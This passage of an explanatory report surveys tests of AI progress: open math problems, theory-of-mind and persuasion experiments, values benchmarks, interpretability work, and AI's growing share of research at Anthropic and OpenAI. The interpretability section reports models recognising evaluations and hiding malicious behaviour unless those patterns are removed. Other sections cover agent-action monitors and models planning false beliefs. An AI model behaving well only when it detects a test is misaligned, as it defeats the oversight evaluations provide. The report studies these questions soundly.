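These results put AI ahead of what people had achieved on some famous problems. They do not show how far ahead, because a problem may stay unsolved when too few people work on it, as well as when people lack the ability to solve it. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

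According to company figures in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), some ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof. If all of them ran throughout, that comes to 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like collective superintelligence than quality superintelligence. OpenAI says the October results took about three hours of ordinary computing each on average, which, if true, makes them harder to explain as collective superintelligence. The zeta function paper was an exception that OpenAI produced by a different procedure. The paper describes its central contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

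The models still cannot do many things. OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI reported results on 372 and claims that the model fully solved about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems it tried. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, remains open, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

A large set of unsolved problems could measure progress well beyond human level, provided that testers fix the list in advance and publish the failures as well as the successes. To separate greater ability from greater effort, they would also have to limit computing power and record how much human work had already gone into each problem. The test would still cover only work in which a correct answer can be recognised. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) describes ten research problems for which proofs are hard to check without expert review.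 In law, management or politics, experts often disagree about which answer is better, and they may be unable to recognise one that is much better than their own.

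## Tests of whether AI understands language, people and values

In most tests of understanding, people supply the correct answers, so a system has little room to score better than they do. A good score can also be misleading, because the questions may have been in the model's training data or the model may have found a superficial cue that reveals the answer.

### Grammar, implied meaning and ambiguity

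Grammar is the easiest part of language to test. Researchers write two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys to the car are lost" and "The keys to the car is lost", and check which one the model considers more probable. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "car", would choose the wrong sentence. In 2020, Alex Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs. The best models at the time handled agreement reliably but struggled with subtler rules, such as where English allows the word "ever". Current models rarely write an ungrammatical sentence, so researchers now mostly test whether models understand what speakers mean but do not say.

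One test of this is the Strange Stories, in which a character says something that is not literally true and the respondent has to explain why. When de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave it to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all four correctly explained the stories about lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. GPT-5 also got the stories about sarcasm and double bluff right. In one sarcasm story, a boy cleaning the kitchen accidentally spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not yet noticed the mess.

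That experiment had no human participants, but *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, over 15 sessions, with about 50 people on each of several tests. GPT-4 did better than people on the Strange Stories, at recognising irony and at taking hints, such as a friend's remark that it is hot in here when she wants someone to open the window. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints but was worse at irony, and Meta's LLaMA2-70B was worse at both. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain GPT-4's scores, because the irony test was not publicly available, and on the other two tests GPT-4 did about as well with stories the researchers had newly written.

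Models have had more trouble with ambiguity. In 2023 Alisa Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell out the possible readings of ambiguous sentences, and human judges accepted its answers far less often than answers written by people. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result shows that a model can write fluently and still miss a second reading. This matters for instructions, because a system that detects only one reading of a request has no basis for asking which one the user meant.

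### The false-belief test

Knowing what someone believes helps you predict what they will do, especially when they are wrong. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind", and they often test it with a story about a false belief. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The tester then asks a child where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. A child who answers "the box" has confused what Sally knows with their own knowledge.

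GPT-5 answers standard false-belief tests almost perfectly. An experiment in the proceedings of the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) used a version for adults, which asks how likely the character is to look in each container. Adults who know where the object really is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there, an error called the curse of knowledge. In 270 trials at each level of reasoning effort, GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100 per cent to the container where the character believed the object was, whatever else the story revealed. GPT-4o was erratic, giving that container 43 per cent when the story did not reveal the object's true location and about 77 per cent when it did.

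The history of these tests is a good reason to be cautious about such scores. Early in 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University found that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests about as well as a nine-year-old. He argued that psychologists had to accept either that language models had theory of mind or that their tests did not measure it.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate, as GPT-3.5 correctly predicted. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. The figure was 98 per cent in a version where Sam could not read, and 87 per cent in one where she had filled the bag and written the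 label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat while John is out, and GPT-3.5 predicted that Mark would think it was still in its old place.

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma. A test can be valid for people, because psychologists have some idea how people reach their answers, but not for a machine that may reach them in another way.

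Kosinski answered some of this with a stricter design in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. If each story had two possible answers, someone guessing would solve about one task in 256, and a model that always chose the object's old location would solve none. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which is about the level of a six-year-old.

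Surface cues could still play some part. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a way to check this by comparing a language model's predictions with people's answers. If patterns among words were enough to solve a false-belief story, the model's predictions should account for people's answers, and whether the character saw the object move should not help predict those answers any further. Sean Trott and colleagues tried this with GPT-3. It did better than chance but worse than people, and its predictions did not fully account for people's answers. People therefore seem to use something that GPT-3 had not learned from text, though later models might have.

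Strachan and colleagues found that a cue could produce a seemingly perfect score on their test of faux pas. In one story, a woman tells her friend that the friend's curtains are horrible, and the respondent has to say whether the woman knew they were new. The correct answer to such questions is always no. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, beat people on this one, apparently because it tended to assume that characters did not know things. GPT-4 did worse than people, usually because it replied that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked whether the character more likely knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. The original scoring therefore ranked LLaMA2-70B above GPT-4, although GPT-4 appeared to be more capable.

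### How current models handle altered stories

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, and newer models may have been trained on them, so De Haan and colleagues wrote two new stories for each of seven of his alterations. The four models that reason before answering earned 91 per cent of the available marks between them on five of the seven alterations. Claude earned full marks on those five with reasoning switched on and 70 per cent with it off. Most of Ullman's findings therefore no longer hold for reasoning models.

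In one of the other two alterations, someone moves an object between transparent containers while its owner is away. In the other, the object lies on top of the containers instead of inside them. In both cases the owner should see where it is on coming back. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers, and every other model scored zero on both alterations. In the summary of its reasoning about one story, which involved a flower on a suitcase, Claude called it "a classic false belief task" and then gave the classic answer. This looks like the behaviour Ullman described, in which a familiar pattern overrides the details.

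There are other explanations. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024), an earlier study of GPT-style models, changed the story of the transparent bag a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. That can't be the whole problem now, because the models that failed with transparent containers had no trouble with a transparent bag. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the hard stories require a mental picture of the room, which people form without noticing.

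The stories may also be harder than they look. Strachan and colleagues gave stories altered like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed half of them. De Haan and colleagues tested no people, so their result shows a weakness in the models, but not that the models do worse than people.

### Planning around what others believe

To help or deceive people, a system would have to do more than answer questions about stories. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could create beliefs in characters. A model might have to make a character called Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is somewhere else. The model could not tell him this and could only move people and objects between rooms. For example, it could let Liam see the machine in the kitchen, send him out and then move the machine. Harder tasks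 involved what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combined up to three goals that had to hold at once.

Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and was the only model to beat the human group of 40 people, who each did 15 tasks after passing two simple ones. The comparison is rough because people used a drag-and-drop display and the models used text. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers built the goals by combining smaller pieces, and success required a working sequence of moves. The researchers also set the same goals in a hospital, a hotel, a military base, a government building and a wedding reception, and this superficial change affected every model, including GPT-5, more than it affected people.

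All the models scored higher at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues regard this as a good sign for alignment, but it is a weak one, because people showed the same difference and because a false belief is harder to create, since the planner has to control what the character does not see. The models' lower scores on false beliefs are therefore evidence of difficulty rather than of reluctance to deceive.

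Some games test whether a model can predict an opponent who is also trying to predict it. For *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 2,099 separate model agents and 251 people play two such games between August and October 2025. In one, the inspection game, the player was an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that predicted the player's choices and took into account how the player would react to the program's choices, so a good player had to consider what the program expected.

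GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from the 67 people who played. GPT-4.1 earned only 18.5. When it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it earned 27.8, which also matched people. GPT-4.1 evidently had much of the ability but used it only when the procedure required it. The same step helped other models less. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved but still scored below people, and its predictions were worse than chance.

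The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters replacing the usual names because models have habits with those words. The opponents were programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to each of them and did better than the 184 people. An answer memorised in training would be little use, since the right move depends on what the opponent has learned so far. But GPT-5's lead may owe a good deal to memory and time, because people had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models' instructions included the history of play and GPT-5 could reason before it answered. The programs also followed one rule consistently, which real people do not do.

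### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues published a much broader test of predicting real people's choices in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained an existing language model on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments written out as text, with the choices participants had made. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than the original model did. In nearly every experiment, it also beat the specialised models that psychologists had built for that type of task.

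Critics dispute what this shows about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be fitted equally well to data unrelated to thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that does not think could make the same choices as one that does, so matching people's choices cannot show that Centaur works as they do.

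Both points are sound, and they matter a great deal to psychologists who want to explain human thought. They matter less to the third premise, since a prediction can be useful however a system arrives at it. But they do affect how far the predictions can be trusted, because a model that has learned regularities from laboratory tasks without the reasons behind them may fail when people face something new. Choices in a short experiment with fixed options are also much easier to predict than whether a government will shut down a data centre.

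### Out-persuading experts

Persuasion can be tested in live conversation, where there is no answer key for an AI to memorise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations about British policy questions and charity. In the policy experiments, people rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

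| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI in that round. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

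For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After each conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence a person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

The evidence suggests that the AI was more persuasive than the experts because it wrote more, and faster, rather than because it understood its listeners better. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its factual claims fell from about 37 a conversation to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. Inaccurate claims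 were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

At human speed, the AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and at its normal speed it was more persuasive because it could say more. Jilk argued that a system would need to understand people's motives and plans to overcome their resistance. These experiments suggest that an AI could change many people's minds without understanding any of those people unusually well.

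Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had agreed to take part, and they were talking with strangers in writing. Salespeople, negotiators or friends might do better than the canvassers and debaters did.

### Judging right and wrong

Testing whether a system knows people's values is harder, because people disagree about the answers. Barnett's claim that language models have made human values easier to specify depends on how well those models judge particular cases.

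In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, an early test of whether AI understands human values. It is a large set of short scenarios about justice, virtue, duty, well-being and everyday morality. In the everyday morality part, a model has to say whether a narrator has done something clearly wrong, and in the well-being part, which of two situations is more pleasant. To keep models from relying on surface cues, the researchers wrote pairs of scenarios that differ slightly but have opposite answers, and built a harder test set from items that simple methods got wrong. They concluded that the models of the time had a promising but incomplete ability to predict human judgements.

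ETHICS is less informative about current models. Its questions and answers have been public for years, so a model might score well because it has memorised them. The test also leaves out difficult cases by design, since the researchers kept an everyday scenario only if the people labelling it agreed. Those people were English speakers from a few Western countries, so a model could pass by learning what nearly everyone in those countries thinks.

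Danica Dillon and colleagues (2025) used harder cases, taken from The Ethicist, an advice column in *The New York Times* by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had Americans compare his replies with advice from GPT-4o. On average, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is impressive for a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. But the ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers, and the persuasion experiments show that readers can be poor judges of whether a fluent text is accurate. Appiah's columns are also public, so GPT-4o may have learned his way of reasoning from some of them.

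Neither study shows whether a model knows the values of people elsewhere. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave OpenAI's models questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. The models' answers were most similar to those of people in Western countries, and the similarity fell steeply with a country's cultural distance from the United States. This shows whose views the models give by default, but a model that answers as an American would may still know what people elsewhere believe.

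In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues tested knowledge more directly by telling GPT models to answer survey questions as a person from a particular country. In most cases, this brought the answers closer to that country's real survey results. The models therefore contained more information about other cultures than their default answers suggested. But a national average hides most of the disagreement within a country, and a survey answer is weak evidence of what someone would decide in a real case. A system that advised people around the world would need to account for both, and to recognize when it should ask people about their views.

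### What researchers find inside the models

Behaviour alone can't fully settle whether a model tracks beliefs and values or has learned many shortcuts. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. One method is to train a probe, a simple formula, to recover some fact from the activations.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with false-belief stories and two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Probes could recover separately what the character believed and what was true, so the models kept the two apart. Because a probe may find information that a model never uses, the researchers also pushed the activations in the directions that the probes had identified. This changed the models' answers, even on types of task that the probes had not been trained on. The result is evidence that models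 do not pass these tests only by copying familiar wording, because some internal record of who believes what affected the answers. That record may still be unreliable in unusual stories.

The largest study of this kind concerns concepts in general. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method at Anthropic that they call the Jacobian lens. It asks how a small change in the activations at one stage of processing would change the model's output, now or later in the text. In symbols, the lens for a stage is the average

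J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

where h is the activation at that stage, h_final is the activation at the last stage, and E means the average over positions in a thousand varied texts. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one text. What remains links patterns of activation to words that they generally dispose the model to say, so the researchers can read off a short list of words at each step, including ones that the model never writes.

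Gurnee and colleagues found that a small, changing set of unspoken words takes part in Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning. When the model was counting to five, for example, the set included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the reply. When the researchers suppressed the set, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare the set to the "global workspace" proposed by one theory of the brain, where a few thoughts at a time become available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

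The most informative result on values comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the researchers had not trained that behaviour. After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared among the model's unspoken words, and when the researchers removed the internal patterns for these words, most of the improvement disappeared. The experiment shows that a concept of honesty can help to produce honest conduct, whereas a behavioural test can show only that a model gives the right answer. It also shows that a model may need special training before the concept has that effect in a given situation.

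Other results make tests of values harder to trust. During behavioural evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in a model's internal processing, which suggests that it had recognised the test. Removing those patterns could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. A model may therefore give good answers partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

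The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Anthropic also used it on its own models, though the work did receive some outside scrutiny before publication. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache put several rounds of questions to the team, and they explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the researchers added findings partly in response.

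## Records of AI's part in AI research

Evidence of how much work an AI company gets out of a model has to come from the company's own records, because test scores do not measure it. Outsiders can check few of the figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, points out that this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

### Code written by Claude

In May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its codebase to Claude. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent. The 80 per cent figure includes only lines that go into production. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

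In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged in 2024. Much of this remainder probably wasn't written by hand. Anthropic says that the remainder includes automatically generated code and that its system for tracing lines to Claude has gaps, and one employee reported having written no code at all for about five months.

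Anthropic also says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not make the next model arrive four years sooner, because without Claude the company would have left the errors alone.

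Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good, though some disagree. The company also has Claude review every proposed change. It tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. People still review code, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

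### Staff estimates and research decisions

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have been working on anyway, which excludes projects they took on only because Claude made them easy. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

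METR, an external reviewer of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, is more doubtful about such surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The review also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

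Other records rely on Claude's judgement. Anthropic has a Claude model decide whether each Claude Code session succeeded, which requires that the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Some of the rise in the success rate may come from users learning which tasks to give Claude and how to describe them, and a Claude judge may miss the same mistakes as the agent it is judging.

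Anthropic's test of research judgement needs more careful reading. The company found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

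The researchers had already made a mistake at each of these moments, so the test favours the model. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude's advice would therefore help most if a researcher knew in advance when she was about to go wrong, but Anthropic found those moments with hindsight. The test does fairly show that newer models do better than older ones on the same decisions.

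### The index on which Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels (AL), which runs from AL0 to AL5. The definitions and results below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

| Level | Division of the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
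|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI at all to less than AL3 | Under 10 per cent |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64 per cent |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26 per cent |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution alone | None in any area measured |

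The share at AL4 had been under 1 per cent in February. That is a very fast change, though a scale with sharp boundaries can make gradual progress look sudden. If most tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised many of them to that level at once. A person still chooses the task, writes the prompt and supervises the work that Claude "leads", so 26 per cent does not mean that Claude runs a quarter of Anthropic's research programme.

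Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements. Another company could apply the same six levels to the same work and get a different result.

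Anthropic also released figures on the scale of this activity. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people. At this scale, nobody can supervise the agents by reading everything they do. The number of agents is a poor measure of how much they achieve, because many could be trying versions of the same idea.

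### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI had aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had done so. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

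On tasks of four to eight hours, people had to step in during more than half of the successful runs, according to Help Net Security's report on the announcement. Because that figure leaves out failed runs, fewer than half of all attempts can have succeeded without help. An intervention might be a one-line hint or an afternoon of work, so the figure doesn't show how much staff time the help took. The name "intern" still fits, because an intern who needs help on half of her successful assignments can save her supervisor a lot of time, but the supervisor has to remain available.

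Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds AI coders far more valuable than it did six months earlier, but it measures the computing power put into research, and the results might have grown much less.

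### Why large shares can bring small gains

Suppose a project used to take a company 100 days, and AI now lets it do 80 days of the work ten times faster. That part takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the whole project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 days and go only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it is the arithmetic behind Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks.

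The same calculation can be applied to Anthropic's index by treating its shares as shares of working time, which is a simplification. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times faster. If the 90 per cent of work at AL3 or above went twice as fast, research would go about 1.8 times faster. Claude could therefore take part in nearly all of Anthropic's research without research going twice as fast.

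This fits Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the technical document that accompanied the model. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This finding is also self-reported, but it is hard to reconcile with taking the eightfold rise in code or the staff's fourfold estimate at face value. Those figures most likely describe the parts of the work that AI speeds up most.

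In its discussion of the future, Anthropic stresses that most progress in AI is incremental. Engineers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at all of this. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, people could spend their time choosing them while Claude did the rest, and each person would direct much more work than before. This is a reasonable argument that AI will make companies faster, but it doesn't establish that the gains will compound. Once people spend all their time choosing problems, a better model that still can't choose them has little left to speed up.

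In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's data that newer models have made no clear progress on tasks taken from the company's real research, even as their scores elsewhere rose. If he is right, this counts strongly against an imminent acceleration, since these tasks are closer to the work that leads to the next model than most public tests are. Uneven results on other tests may help explain the lack of progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. In an optimisation problem, a model has a score to improve at every step, but when looking for an obscure bug, it may get no sign of progress until it finds the bug.

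However, a flat result on one set of tasks is weaker evidence than a flat pace of research. If every task requires several abilities and models lack one, scores can stay low while the other abilities improve, then rise quickly once models gain the missing one. Companies may also get a good deal of help from a model that cannot finish such tasks alone.

### Friction that grows with scale

Nathan Lambert argues that friction grows with scale, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the part of the work that AI does not speed up stays the same size. He expects models to become central to how companies develop AI, but thinks that the more agents and computing power a company puts on a problem, the more of the effort it loses to repetition and other waste.

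If the extra output in the earlier example also gave people more to review and coordinate, so that the remaining 20 days became 30, the project would take 38 days and go 2.6 times faster instead of 3.6. Both problems already occur at Anthropic, where human review slows down code and employees now produce many more ideas, tools and simulations than the company has the capacity to pursue.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the allocation of computing power within an AI company as a source of friction, because it involves bureaucracy and internal politics, which seem much harder to automate than programming. In the essay's example, a company has 800 researchers looking for efficiency gains within the present approach and 200 looking for new approaches. If AI multiplied the first group by ten, efficiency might improve ten times as fast. But if people had already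 been finding most of the practical gains, it might improve only twice as fast, or 20 per cent faster. The number of automated researchers is not enough to predict which of these will happen.

Lambert explains persuasively why adding agents brings less than proportionate gains, as Trammell's work on parallel research also predicts. It is less clear that friction would stop an acceleration. A company could limit the losses by getting better at finding and removing bottlenecks, and AI may be able to help. The outcome depends on whether friction grows faster than the models' abilities, and no company has published a measurement of this.

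### What studies of programmers found

Outside the AI companies, researchers have compared programmers' impressions and activity with what they achieved. The best-known study is METR's randomised trial of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated the cut at 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

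The tools in that trial date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of today's tools. The gap between how fast people thought they worked and their measured speed is the more lasting result, because people using better models may still misjudge their own speed. That gap is the main reason to treat the fourfold estimate at Anthropic with caution.

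METR reported a follow-up trial in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now seemed to finish tasks in about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new participants in about 4 per cent less, but in both groups the margin of error included no effect. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI, so some stayed out of the trial and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use AI. The trial therefore probably missed the cases in which AI helped most, and METR regarded the result as unreliable. In a later METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. This is a much smaller effect than Anthropic's researchers reported, though both figures are based on opinion.

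Faster programming may also cause problems that appear only later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but this advantage soon faded. Their code also became more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checks, and these effects lasted. The study found that the added complexity and warnings contributed to the later slowdown.

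In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the top of that range, activity is 2.8 times its old level and releases are 1.3 times theirs, so each release involves more than twice as much activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have improved each release, but if users valued the improvements highly, more of them would probably have downloaded the software.

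Unlike these projects, AI companies have better models than the public does, and their staff know how to use them. Their equivalent of the download is a better model for the same computing power, and neither merged code nor the share of tasks that Claude leads measures that.

### Separating feedback from money and chips

A company can develop AI faster every year without benefiting from self-improvement. On 5 November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. This does not contradict the system card's finding, which concerned only the effect of AI. Staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues.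 Growth of that size could speed up research by itself.

They propose a way to account for it. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the growth rate of its total research effort is the average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by how much it spends on each:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃

Here g is the growth rate of research effort, and each s is the share of the budget that goes on one input, whose growth rate is the matching g. Suppose a company spends 30 per cent of its budget on staff, 60 per cent on chips for experiments and 10 per cent on chips for running AI researchers. In one year it doubles the first, triples the second and increases the third tenfold. With growth rates in logarithms, the formula gives

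0.3 ln 2 + 0.6 ln 3 + 0.1 ln 10 ≈ 1.10

which means that research effort has tripled. The company bought the whole of that increase, and would have got it even if its models had not improved at all. Only progress beyond what a tripling of effort should bring would be evidence of feedback from better models.

The pace of progress alone does not show how much AI contributes. It could double for other reasons, and it could also stay steady while AI is helping. Because ideas get harder to find, a company might need more and more effort just to keep its pace constant. If better AI supplied that effort, AI would be contributing to its own improvement even though the pace had not changed.

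Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for several figures that would help to tell these cases apart:

- **Computing power used to train each model since 2024.** Together with test scores, this would show how fast algorithms are improving once the effect of larger training runs has been removed.
- **Spending on research, divided by input.** Companies would report staff, data, experiments and the running of AI researchers separately, with researchers and engineers counted apart.
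- **The share of technical advances that AI produced.** This is closer to a result than a count of lines or agents, although someone has to decide what counts as an advance and who deserves the credit.
- **A randomised trial of extra capability.** A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, and compare their progress.

The trial would be the most direct test. Existing studies mostly compare people who use AI with people who don't, but the 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration concerns how much each improvement in AI adds to research. The trial could also avoid METR's difficulty in finding people willing to work without AI, because every team would have a good model. To isolate the effect, the company would have to give both groups the same number of staff and chips, and judge them by what their work added to the next model.

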